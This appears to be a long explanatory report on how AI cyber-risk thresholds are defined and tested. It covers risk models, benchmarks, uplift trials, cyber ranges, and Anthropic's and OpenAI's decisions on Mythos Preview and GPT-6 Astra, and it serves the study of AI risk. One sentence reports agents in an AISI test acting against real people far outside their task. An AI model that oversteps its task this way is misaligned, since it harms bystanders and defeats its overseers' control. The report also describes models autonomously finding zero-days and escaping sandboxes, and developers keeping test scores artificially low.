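Researchers at SaferAI and other organisations have put estimates into networks of this kind. The nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In each one, the researchers calculate a year's expected damage by multiplying four factors:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

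They work out the chance of success stage by stage, as with the earlier hospital attack. They first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. Then they estimate how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty.

An invented case shows why all four factors matter. Without AI, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs victims $500,000, for a total of $20 million. With AI, 250 groups each make eight attempts, 6% succeed, and each success costs $600,000. No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total rises to $72 million, 3.6 times as high. A threshold that covered only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

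The estimate of each factor is a range, because experts are unsure. The researchers use a computer to draw a random value from each range and multiply the values, then repeat this many times to get a spread of possible totals. With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor was the main cause across all of them.

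In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The drop may be due more to the method than to the attackers. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. The model's answers suggested that the AI tools of the time might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower than those for attackers without AI, which lowered some of the averages.

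### Can anyone trust the estimates?

Many of the numbers in the nine models are guesses, which is an obvious weakness. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. When human and simulated experts judged the same scenario, the humans expected far larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. A developer using a threshold based on such a model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which group it asked.

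The researchers reply that no objective data link a test score to an increase in real attacks. Controlled experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's espionage service with and without AI. Experiments also cannot cover models that do not yet exist. The researchers note that the nuclear industry relies on expert judgement too. To try to limit individual biases, they had the experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They also say that experts can see exactly where they disagree when estimates are published as numbers, but not when they are given as a phrase like "significant uplift". They advise against using their figures directly for decisions.

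A guess can also lose influence as evidence accumulates. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 60% of a model's phishing emails would get past a filter, and the developer treats this as worth ten observations. If 12 of 40 test emails (30%) then get through, the combined estimate is (6 + 12) / 50, or 36%, which is much closer to the test result than to the guess. This works well for emails but doesn't help much with worms that do $10 billion in damage, because there have been so few.

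Another objection is that multiplying assumes the factors are more independent than they are. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, criminals carry out 1,000 successful attacks that cost $100,000 each. In the other, large profits have drawn in more criminals, who carry out 10,000 successful attacks that cost $1 million each. The expected damage is $5.05 billion. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost gives only about $3 billion, because it doesn't account for the two rising together.

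The nine models allow for some of these connections. Experts estimate each stage of an attack assuming that the previous stage succeeded, and all the factors depend on the AI's test scores. Each random draw also takes all its values from one expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. But the researchers acknowledge that treating every stage as a complete success or failure loses information. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces, for example, is more likely to fail later. They simplified the models in such ways partly because each extra connection would require more estimates from experts who already had dozens to give.

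The models also assume that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI and that attackers can get around every safeguard. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated risk. But people are bad at estimating rare disasters, so the models may understate that risk. The researchers suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds some amount, rather than the average damage. In the human experts' estimates, a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the range, so a threshold for average damage could restrict an AI model that a threshold for typical damage would allow.

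Experts could estimate the total damage directly instead of estimating each part. They might then account for things the formula leaves out, such as hospitals spending more on security after a bad year. But if two experts gave different totals, the totals alone wouldn't explain why. Asking for both the total and the parts would at least show when the formula's result differs from the experts' overall estimate.

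### When a speed limit is a good model

A car travelling at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one travelling at 30. Yet a limit of 30 makes sense, even though the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, because drivers know in advance what the law requires, the police can check whether they comply, and everyone faces the same rule. The same could be true of Magic's tenfold rule. It would be enough to show that a fixed number in that region works better than arguing over every model, without showing that a tenfold saving is dangerous and a ninefold one is safe.

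A vague rule can also guide people. Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) discusses a law, considered by an Ohio court in 1917, that required drivers to travel at a "reasonable" speed. He argues that drivers must use their judgement about the road to follow such a standard, which respects their intelligence in a way that a numerical limit does not. A developer who takes "significant help" seriously might likewise notice a danger that no numerical test covers.

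*Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* points out that people who must follow a rule containing vague words may apply it differently from the officials who enforce it. A driver who thinks 60 is a reasonable speed, for example, may have to persuade a court. The problem is worse with voluntary AI thresholds, because usually no official enforces them and the company judges its own model. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes even where the law does not determine the answer, but nobody has that duty for most disputes over cyber thresholds.

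The argument that every speed limit is arbitrary can justify a particular limit only if it falls among the borderline cases. A motorway limit of 5 miles per hour would be just as clear as one of 70, but nobody could justify it that way. Similarly, a cyber threshold would be indefensible if it covered every model able to delete files, or if it excluded a model able to break into most of a country's hospitals.

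The measured quantity also has to keep tracking the danger. Speed does this fairly well, since a faster car hits harder. A test score is easier to manipulate, because a developer with a release date to meet can stop looking for better prompts while the score is just below the threshold. The score then looks reassuring, but the model is no safer. Even a measurement made in good faith can go out of date as other tools improve.

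A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a wider safety margin than a council that sets a speed limit, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if it has made a mistake. A council can lower a limit that turns out to be too high, and small errors near the limit usually have small consequences.

Many American states have long combined speed limits with a general duty to drive at a reasonable speed, so a driver doing 30 in thick fog can break the law even if the limit is higher. AI developers could likewise set a threshold at which they must investigate a model closely, while remaining responsible for dangers below it. If the threshold were a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days, a model that achieved a ninefold cut would not automatically count as safe.

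## What evaluators measure instead

A developer that sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days still has to find out whether its model meets that threshold. It cannot test the model by attacking a working hospital or by hiring criminals to use it. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks whose results stand in for a harmful ability they cannot test directly. A proxy task is useful only if better performance on it corresponds to greater danger.

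### From a harm scenario to a pass mark

In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues show how a developer can derive a test from the broad claim that releasing the model would not create an unacceptable cyber risk.

The developer first chooses harm scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Such an attacker might be a data analyst with no security training who wants to break into a power company. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the scenarios that demand the least skill, because a model that is no help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This rule works better for people than for models, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people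 find hard, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The developer then looks for the steps that hold the attacker back. Suppose the analyst can run a published tool but cannot find a new flaw in the power company's software or write an exploit for it. Goemans and colleagues test these two abilities with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a computer system, and normally has to get past the system's protections to reach it. A computer can mark the answer by checking whether the string is correct.

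Next, the developer sets a threshold by testing people on the same puzzles. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 15% of them, and apprentices with a year or two of security experience solve 45%. The model crosses the threshold if the analyst solves 45% with its help.

Finally, the developer runs the test. It can have non-experts work with the model, or let the model work alone, with or without a person supervising. A model may do less when a novice chats with it than when it runs in an agent somebody else has built, so a developer that tests only one arrangement could miss the more dangerous one. If every score stays below 45% and the developer can defend its elicitation, it may claim that the model does not turn non-experts into apprentices.

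Goemans and colleagues list ways this argument could fail. They want outsiders to check the choice of puzzles, because a developer in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to choose ones the model is bad at. Scores on separate steps may also combine in unexpected ways. A model that finds the flaw in 40% of programs, and can exploit 40% of the flaws it is given, might manage both steps on anywhere from none to 40% of programs, depending on how much its successes overlap.

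The template also covers only attacks that resemble past ones. Evaluators can't write a proxy task for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. For those attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring the model for problems after release and withdrawing it if necessary. They acknowledge that harm might happen before the model can be withdrawn, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

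### Four working definitions

Any test depends on a definition of danger, even if its designers never state one. The safety case template defines danger as lifting an attacker to a higher class of skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue instead that the main risk is AI making attack stages much faster, cheaper and easier when they used to be slow, expensive or beyond most attackers.

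Evaluators measure how much time, labour and expertise an attack takes, and how hard it is to repeat on many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues propose doing this for a set of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods. They chose the attacks by drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the stages that hold attackers back and had 50 new challenges written to test AI on those stages.

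The stage of an attack that an AI helps with affects the cost as well as the chance of success. In a hypothetical attack that costs $60,000, halving the $5,000 spent on reconnaissance cuts the total by about 4%, while halving the $40,000 spent on finding a flaw cuts it by 33%.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, and reported mainly how many challenges it solved, not how much money or time it would save an attacker. It solved 12 of the 50. Its success rate was 40% for stealth challenges, 30% for writing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and about 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities, differences that an overall score would have hidden. The researchers concluded that the model could neither carry out an end-to-end attack nor help much with a serious one, and that other evaluators were paying too little attention to stealth.

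Irregular starts from a list of skills in five main groups: reconnaissance, building malware and other tools, using such tools, staying hidden, and getting in through flaws or deception. It adds a short list of "cyber-strengths", rare advantages that would let an attacker hit far more targets or defeat hardened ones. Examples include breaking common encryption and having a software company's internal documents. The classification omits planning and general programming because neither is unique to hacking, although Irregular says poor planning commonly holds AI systems back. A model could therefore become much more dangerous by learning to plan, without gaining any listed skill, so Irregular monitors planning separately.

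The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark, or 3CB (Anurin et al., 2024), has the simplest definition of the four. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025), it uses newly written tests to measure how well models perform common offensive tasks.

| Method | What counts as danger | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3CB | Performing common offensive tasks | Unusual attacks that its tests do not cover |
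| Irregular's classification | Practical skill in five areas, plus a few decisive advantages | Gains from better planning or programming |
| Google DeepMind's cost analysis | Making an expensive stage of a typical attack cheap | Attacks unlike those in the basket |
| Safety case template | Lifting an attacker to a higher class of skill | New kinds of attack, and more attacks at the same level of skill |

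The last omission is serious because attackers used AI in the autumn of 2026 to make far more attempts with ordinary methods. Goemans and colleagues wanted later versions of the template to cover larger and more frequent attacks. The cost analysis already covers them, because it includes how easily an attacker can repeat an attack.

### Puzzles and exploits

Many evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges because they are cheap, safe and easy to mark. But these challenges leave out much of what makes an attack hard. Rodriguez and colleagues note that a company network may have thousands of machines, and an intruder has to work out which are worth attacking, whereas a typical challenge has one machine or a handful. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute had moved beyond adapting public challenges because they lacked realism, complexity and defensive monitoring.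 Someone solving a challenge also knows that there is a flaw to find, which an attacker seldom knows.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes an even simpler kind of test. Amazon gave the model public question-and-answer sets on security and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, and measured the share it solved in a single response. Such a test is easy to repeat, but it leaves out the trial and error that hacking largely consists of. Public questions may also appear in a model's training data, so a good score can reflect memory. Amazon supplemented these tests with studies in which experts worked with the model.

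Exploit benchmarks come closer to what an attacker needs. ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used on Astra, measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It doesn't test whether the model could have found the vulnerability. CyberGym tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in real software projects, and *SecRespond* (2026) notes that AI agents working on it have found zero-days that the projects' maintainers had missed.

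Irregular's FrontierCyber goes further by giving models current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had predicted how hard each challenge would be, but Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. It seems that even specialists cannot reliably predict how difficult a task will be for a model, which is a problem for any pass mark based on difficulty.

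A test can use real software and still be easier than a real attack. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, so an attacker facing an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra also scored almost the same as its predecessor on evading detection, 52% against 51%, while improving on every other group of tests. A benchmark that tested only exploits would not have shown this difference.

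### How long a task can a model finish?

Success rates on different tests are hard to compare, and once a model solves every task in a test, its score cannot rise. Time horizons address the first problem by measuring tasks in human working time. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task in a set, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that rate on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

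The tasks cover skills such as exploiting websites and taking compiled programs apart to see how they work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Technical non-experts can typically solve the easiest tasks. Apprentice tasks call for one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten.

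In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

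By then AISI had almost run out of hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the limit on the model's budget. If a model never fails, nobody can calculate how long a task would have to be before it started to fail.

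That limit was 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per task. AISI keeps it low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A separate study by Lyptus Research gives an idea of how much the budget matters. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The study also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equals ten months of progress.

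The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and it has few timings for the longest tasks. The overall trend is more certain than any single figure. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and METR's results for ordinary software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

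Even a perfect time horizon would measure how long tasks take, which doesn't show how much harm they could do. Solving a 12-hour puzzle about an obscure program could do less harm than completing a 20-minute task that opens a hospital's patient records.

### Trials with people

Several companies' thresholds refer to how much a model helps people, so the most direct test is to give people a model and measure how much better they do, which researchers call a human uplift trial. Meta ran one in 2024 with its model Llama 3 405B, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model. The researchers recorded which phases of the attack each person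 completed and how long each phase took.

Because everyone used the model second, the benefit of an hour's practice could be mistaken for help from the model, and tiredness could hide any real help. Giving half the participants the model first would have controlled for both. Participants also had only an hour with the model, while someone who means to break into a power company can spend weeks learning to use one well. Goemans and colleagues add that volunteers do not share a criminal's motives or constraints.

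Small trials also miss effects that would matter. Suppose 10 of 31 people succeed without a model, and 16 of another 31 succeed with one. The gain is 19 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 24 points either way, so the model might have made no difference. Larger trials cost more, and the model may be out of date before they finish. This is probably why evaluators publish far more tests of models working alone, even though a model can help a novice with a job that the model could not finish by itself.

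### Simulated networks

In a cyber range, a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's first corporate range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In results AISI published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on the corporate range and three of ten on the industrial one.

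The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an earlier version of Mythos completed the corporate range in three of ten attempts and never completed the industrial one. AISI takes the improvement as a sign that a model's abilities can change noticeably between official releases. That is plausible, but the difference between three and six successes in ten on the corporate range could easily be chance.

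Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. The model started with access to the network, no security team was looking for it, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also cautions that when a model gets stuck, evaluators cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the NCSC. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. The model starts with no login details and has to gain administrator control of the research systems. The builders planted a route through The Last Ones but deliberately left Zero Energy without one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero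 Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the builders predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
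| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

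Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the externally facing machines, so the test hardly measured how well they could get in. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching it. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. Other features made the test harder. The network had none of the forgotten old machines common in real companies, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh thought it might be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also ran the test with the internet off, whereas real attackers can look things up online.

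AISI has reason to be careful about giving agents internet access. It did so in an earlier cyber test, to match the tools an attacker would have, and in August it reported that some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in this field between rigour and realism. Safety now limits realism too, because models capable enough to need realistic tests can also do damage during them.

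The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that AISI can measure separately how well a model gets in and what it does afterwards.

### When a failure is worth more than a success

An attack fails if any necessary stage fails. A model that cannot write the exploit the analyst needs is therefore no use for breaking into the power company, even if it is good at everything else. Even if it can write the exploit, the analyst still has to get in, avoid notice and do some damage. Failure at a necessary step can thus rule out a whole scenario, while success removes only one of several obstacles.

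This is why Goemans and colleagues call a proxy task adequate only if failing it implies that the scenario is of no concern. Passing it need not imply danger, so a developer can deliberately choose a task easier than the real attack. Any model capable of the attack would then pass, along with many that are not capable of it.

The reasoning depends on the test being well made. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

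| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with thorough elicitation | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Easy, with poor elicitation | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Very hard | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |

With an easy, thorough test, a failure lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%, while a pass raises it only to 32%. If elicitation is poor, a failure is much less reassuring, because too many dangerous models fail. On a very hard test, a pass is strong evidence of danger, but a failure is weak evidence of safety.

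Zero Energy is a test of the last kind. It has no planted route, so AISI could not be sure that there was any way through. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the test, its failures might have meant either that it lacked the skill or that the network had no way through. The Astra models' success proved that a route existed, so a later model's failure will be more informative, at least until AISI fixes the router and changes the network.

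Passing Zero Energy shows that a model has the ability under test conditions, which doesn't establish that it is dangerous in the real world. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets or better software around the models might have improved the results. That is right for the simulated network, but the result is not strictly a floor for attacks on real companies, where a security team might stop a model that succeeded in the simulation. Haigh said the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

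Reassuring test results also go out of date. In October 2025, *PACEbench* (2025) reported tests of seven leading models and concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". Seven months later, a newer model had completed both of AISI's ranges. The conclusion may well have been correct for the seven models, but a hospital that relied on it to plan its 2026 spending would have made a mistake.

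### Do the tests capture risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object more broadly that measuring a model's capabilities cannot by itself show the risk it poses. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the consequences. In their view, a benchmark identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. It measures how reliably a model can do something harmful, but whether attackers will use the model depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use and gets past defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are and what they attack.

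Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails, and researchers then measured how persuasive such emails were. Yet the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another organisation's phishing count fell suddenly that March, apparently because a service offering free web addresses had closed. The pair infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If so, the tests of fluent writing may have measured the wrong skill.

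The figures are weaker evidence than they look. They count attacks, so they would miss criminals who sent the same number of emails but fooled more people. They also cover only the first year or so, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools. But the pair's general point does not depend on phishing. The Frontier Model Forum also lists how test performance translates into risk as an open question.

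The ranges of 2026 address part of the objection. A model that completes The Last Ones has linked 32 steps, so the result reflects more than one isolated skill. AISI also reports costs, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted evaluators to include. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost $168 each, so an attacker with $10,000 and access to the model without its safeguards could pay for about 60. Attackers can get weaker models more easily. In July, AISI found that the best models with published weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. A full-length run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got much less far into The Last Ones, but an attacker could pay for many attempts at that price.

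No cyber range measures how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. Zero Energy ends when the model controls the research systems. In a real company, the damage would depend on what those systems hold, whether there are backups and how quickly somebody notices. The test doesn't cover any of these factors.

Evidence about adoption has come from real attacks. The NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 makes it hard to argue that criminals are ignoring these tools. It also supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda in one respect, because the attackers used cheap models and old weaknesses. Running cheap models against hundreds of badly configured networks would have been more useful for predicting that rise than running the best model against Zero Energy.

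## How the definitions were applied to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that could find unknown flaws in major software and write exploits for them largely by itself. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, although its main safety policy did not require this. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of its scale on 1 September and released it broadly two days later.

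### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, according to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's 7 April report on the model's abilities and risks.

*Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, lists the main results. Mythos solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking puzzles Anthropic gave it. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had also scored 100%, so Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the best models. On CyberGym, Mythos reproduced 83% of the flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

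A test on the Firefox browser showed a much bigger jump. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 types of crash in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages, and asked it to turn them into exploits that run an attacker's code. In 250 attempts, Mythos fully succeeded 72.4% of the time and made partial progress in another 11.6%. Opus 4.6 made at least partial progress in only 15.2%. But nearly all of Mythos's successful attempts used the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed them, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. The 72.4% figure is still alarming while those two bugs remain unpatched, because an attacker needs only one that works. The 4.4% figure is a better guide to what Mythos could do to a browser whose developers had already fixed the most exploitable bugs.

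Outside testers also found that Mythos could attack small company networks from start to finish if they had weak security, little monitoring and no active defences. But it could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment or find a new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Its results kept improving as its token budget grew.

### A restriction that no rule required

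Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and its terms limited them to cybersecurity work. It explained that the same skills that made the model valuable to defenders could speed up attacks if the model were broadly available. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor these organisations' requests but did not block any, because it trusted the organisations to use the model for defence.

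In a footnote, Anthropic stated that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy, rewritten in February, had the company assess four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The four dangers do not include people using the model for cyberattacks, although a misaligned model could also use its hacking skills. Anthropic could therefore rate catastrophic risk as low and, in the same document, withhold the model largely because of its cyber skills.

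On a favourable reading, Anthropic's judgement worked where it had no formal threshold to apply. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares Anthropic's decision on Mythos with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger. Anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos to obtain exploits for, in the blogger's view, essentially all the world's software. That claim overstates the test results, which include a sandbox that Mythos could not break. But the contrast with GPT-2 is fair, and Anthropic acted within six weeks of first using the model internally. A rule written in advance might have worked less well. If Anthropic had set a threshold at a perfect score on Cybench, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it, and the rule would not have distinguished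 the two models.

The unfavourable reading is that the policy failed to cover the main danger. A policy on catastrophic risk should help a company decide when a model is too dangerous to release, but this one had no threshold for the risk that kept Mythos from the public. The wording that Anthropic dropped in February gave new chains of zero-day exploits as an example of a dangerous ability, which is close to what Mythos could do. Without such a threshold, the company was free to release the model, and managers under more commercial pressure could decide to release the next one.

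The policy also set no condition for lifting the restriction. After August, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Fable's safeguards may well justify its release, but there is no published standard that Mythos Preview failed in April and Fable 5.1 later passed.

Even where the policy did apply, its wording was vague. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when the company "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, but it did not define public deployment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that the company probably broke this rule. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, but some partners had already used Mythos for several weeks. The post finds no principled reason to count access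 for about 40 further organisations as public deployment but not the earlier access for companies such as Microsoft and Google.

Another rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that a model in internal use posed "significant" risks beyond those of its public models. If Anthropic had determined this on 24 February, the deadline would have fallen in late March. But the policy did not say when the company had to make the determination, and Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as "significant". The post leaves open whether Anthropic broke this rule, and acknowledges that such details matter mainly as a sign of whether the company can follow its own checklist.

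The two readings are compatible, since one concerns the decision and the other the policy. The decision looks sound on the evidence Anthropic had, which is some reason to trust the people who made it. But it is not evidence that other people applying the same policy would have made the same decision.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI did have a formal threshold, set out in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier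 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence that they had. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold.

A model can meet the threshold in two ways, and OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns one of them. It requires the model to find zero-days "of all severity levels" and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.

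Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests only whether a model can write exploits. Because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

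During this newer test, Astra also found two zero-days that nobody had given it and used them in an exploit. These are stronger evidence than either score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and a model can hardly have memorised a flaw that the software's makers did not know about.

OpenAI's experts then led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to "root", the account with full control.

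| Wording of the threshold | Published evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Develop functional exploits | The perfect ExploitBench score, the newer V8 test and the expert-led assessments | Good |
| Identify zero-days | Two in the V8 test, and others in the browser and operating system | Good |
| All severity levels | High-severity flaws in V8, a full browser takeover and full control of an operating system | Good for severe flaws, which matter most |
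| Many systems | V8, one browser and one operating system | Weak |
| Hardened | A browser with its sandbox on and a hardened operating system | Good for products, but no test of a defended organisation |
| Real-world critical systems | Software of a kind that critical systems run on | Indirect |
| Without human intervention | Experts led the strongest tests, and OpenAI did not say how much they helped | Unclear |

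### What "many" and "hardened" meant

OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many". Its announcement describes two or three products, depending on whether the browser in the expert-led assessment uses V8. Even three is a low count if "many" refers to products, but if it refers to machines, a flaw in one popular browser is enough because so many people use it.

OpenAI may instead have treated the browser and the operating system as a sample, since a model that can break into such well-protected products can probably break into many weaker ones. This is the most sensible interpretation, but it assumes that a model does better on easier targets. Irregular's tests cast some doubt on that, because Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. But the tests covered a wide range of real software and devices, so they are better evidence that Astra can break into "many" targets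 than anything in OpenAI's announcement.

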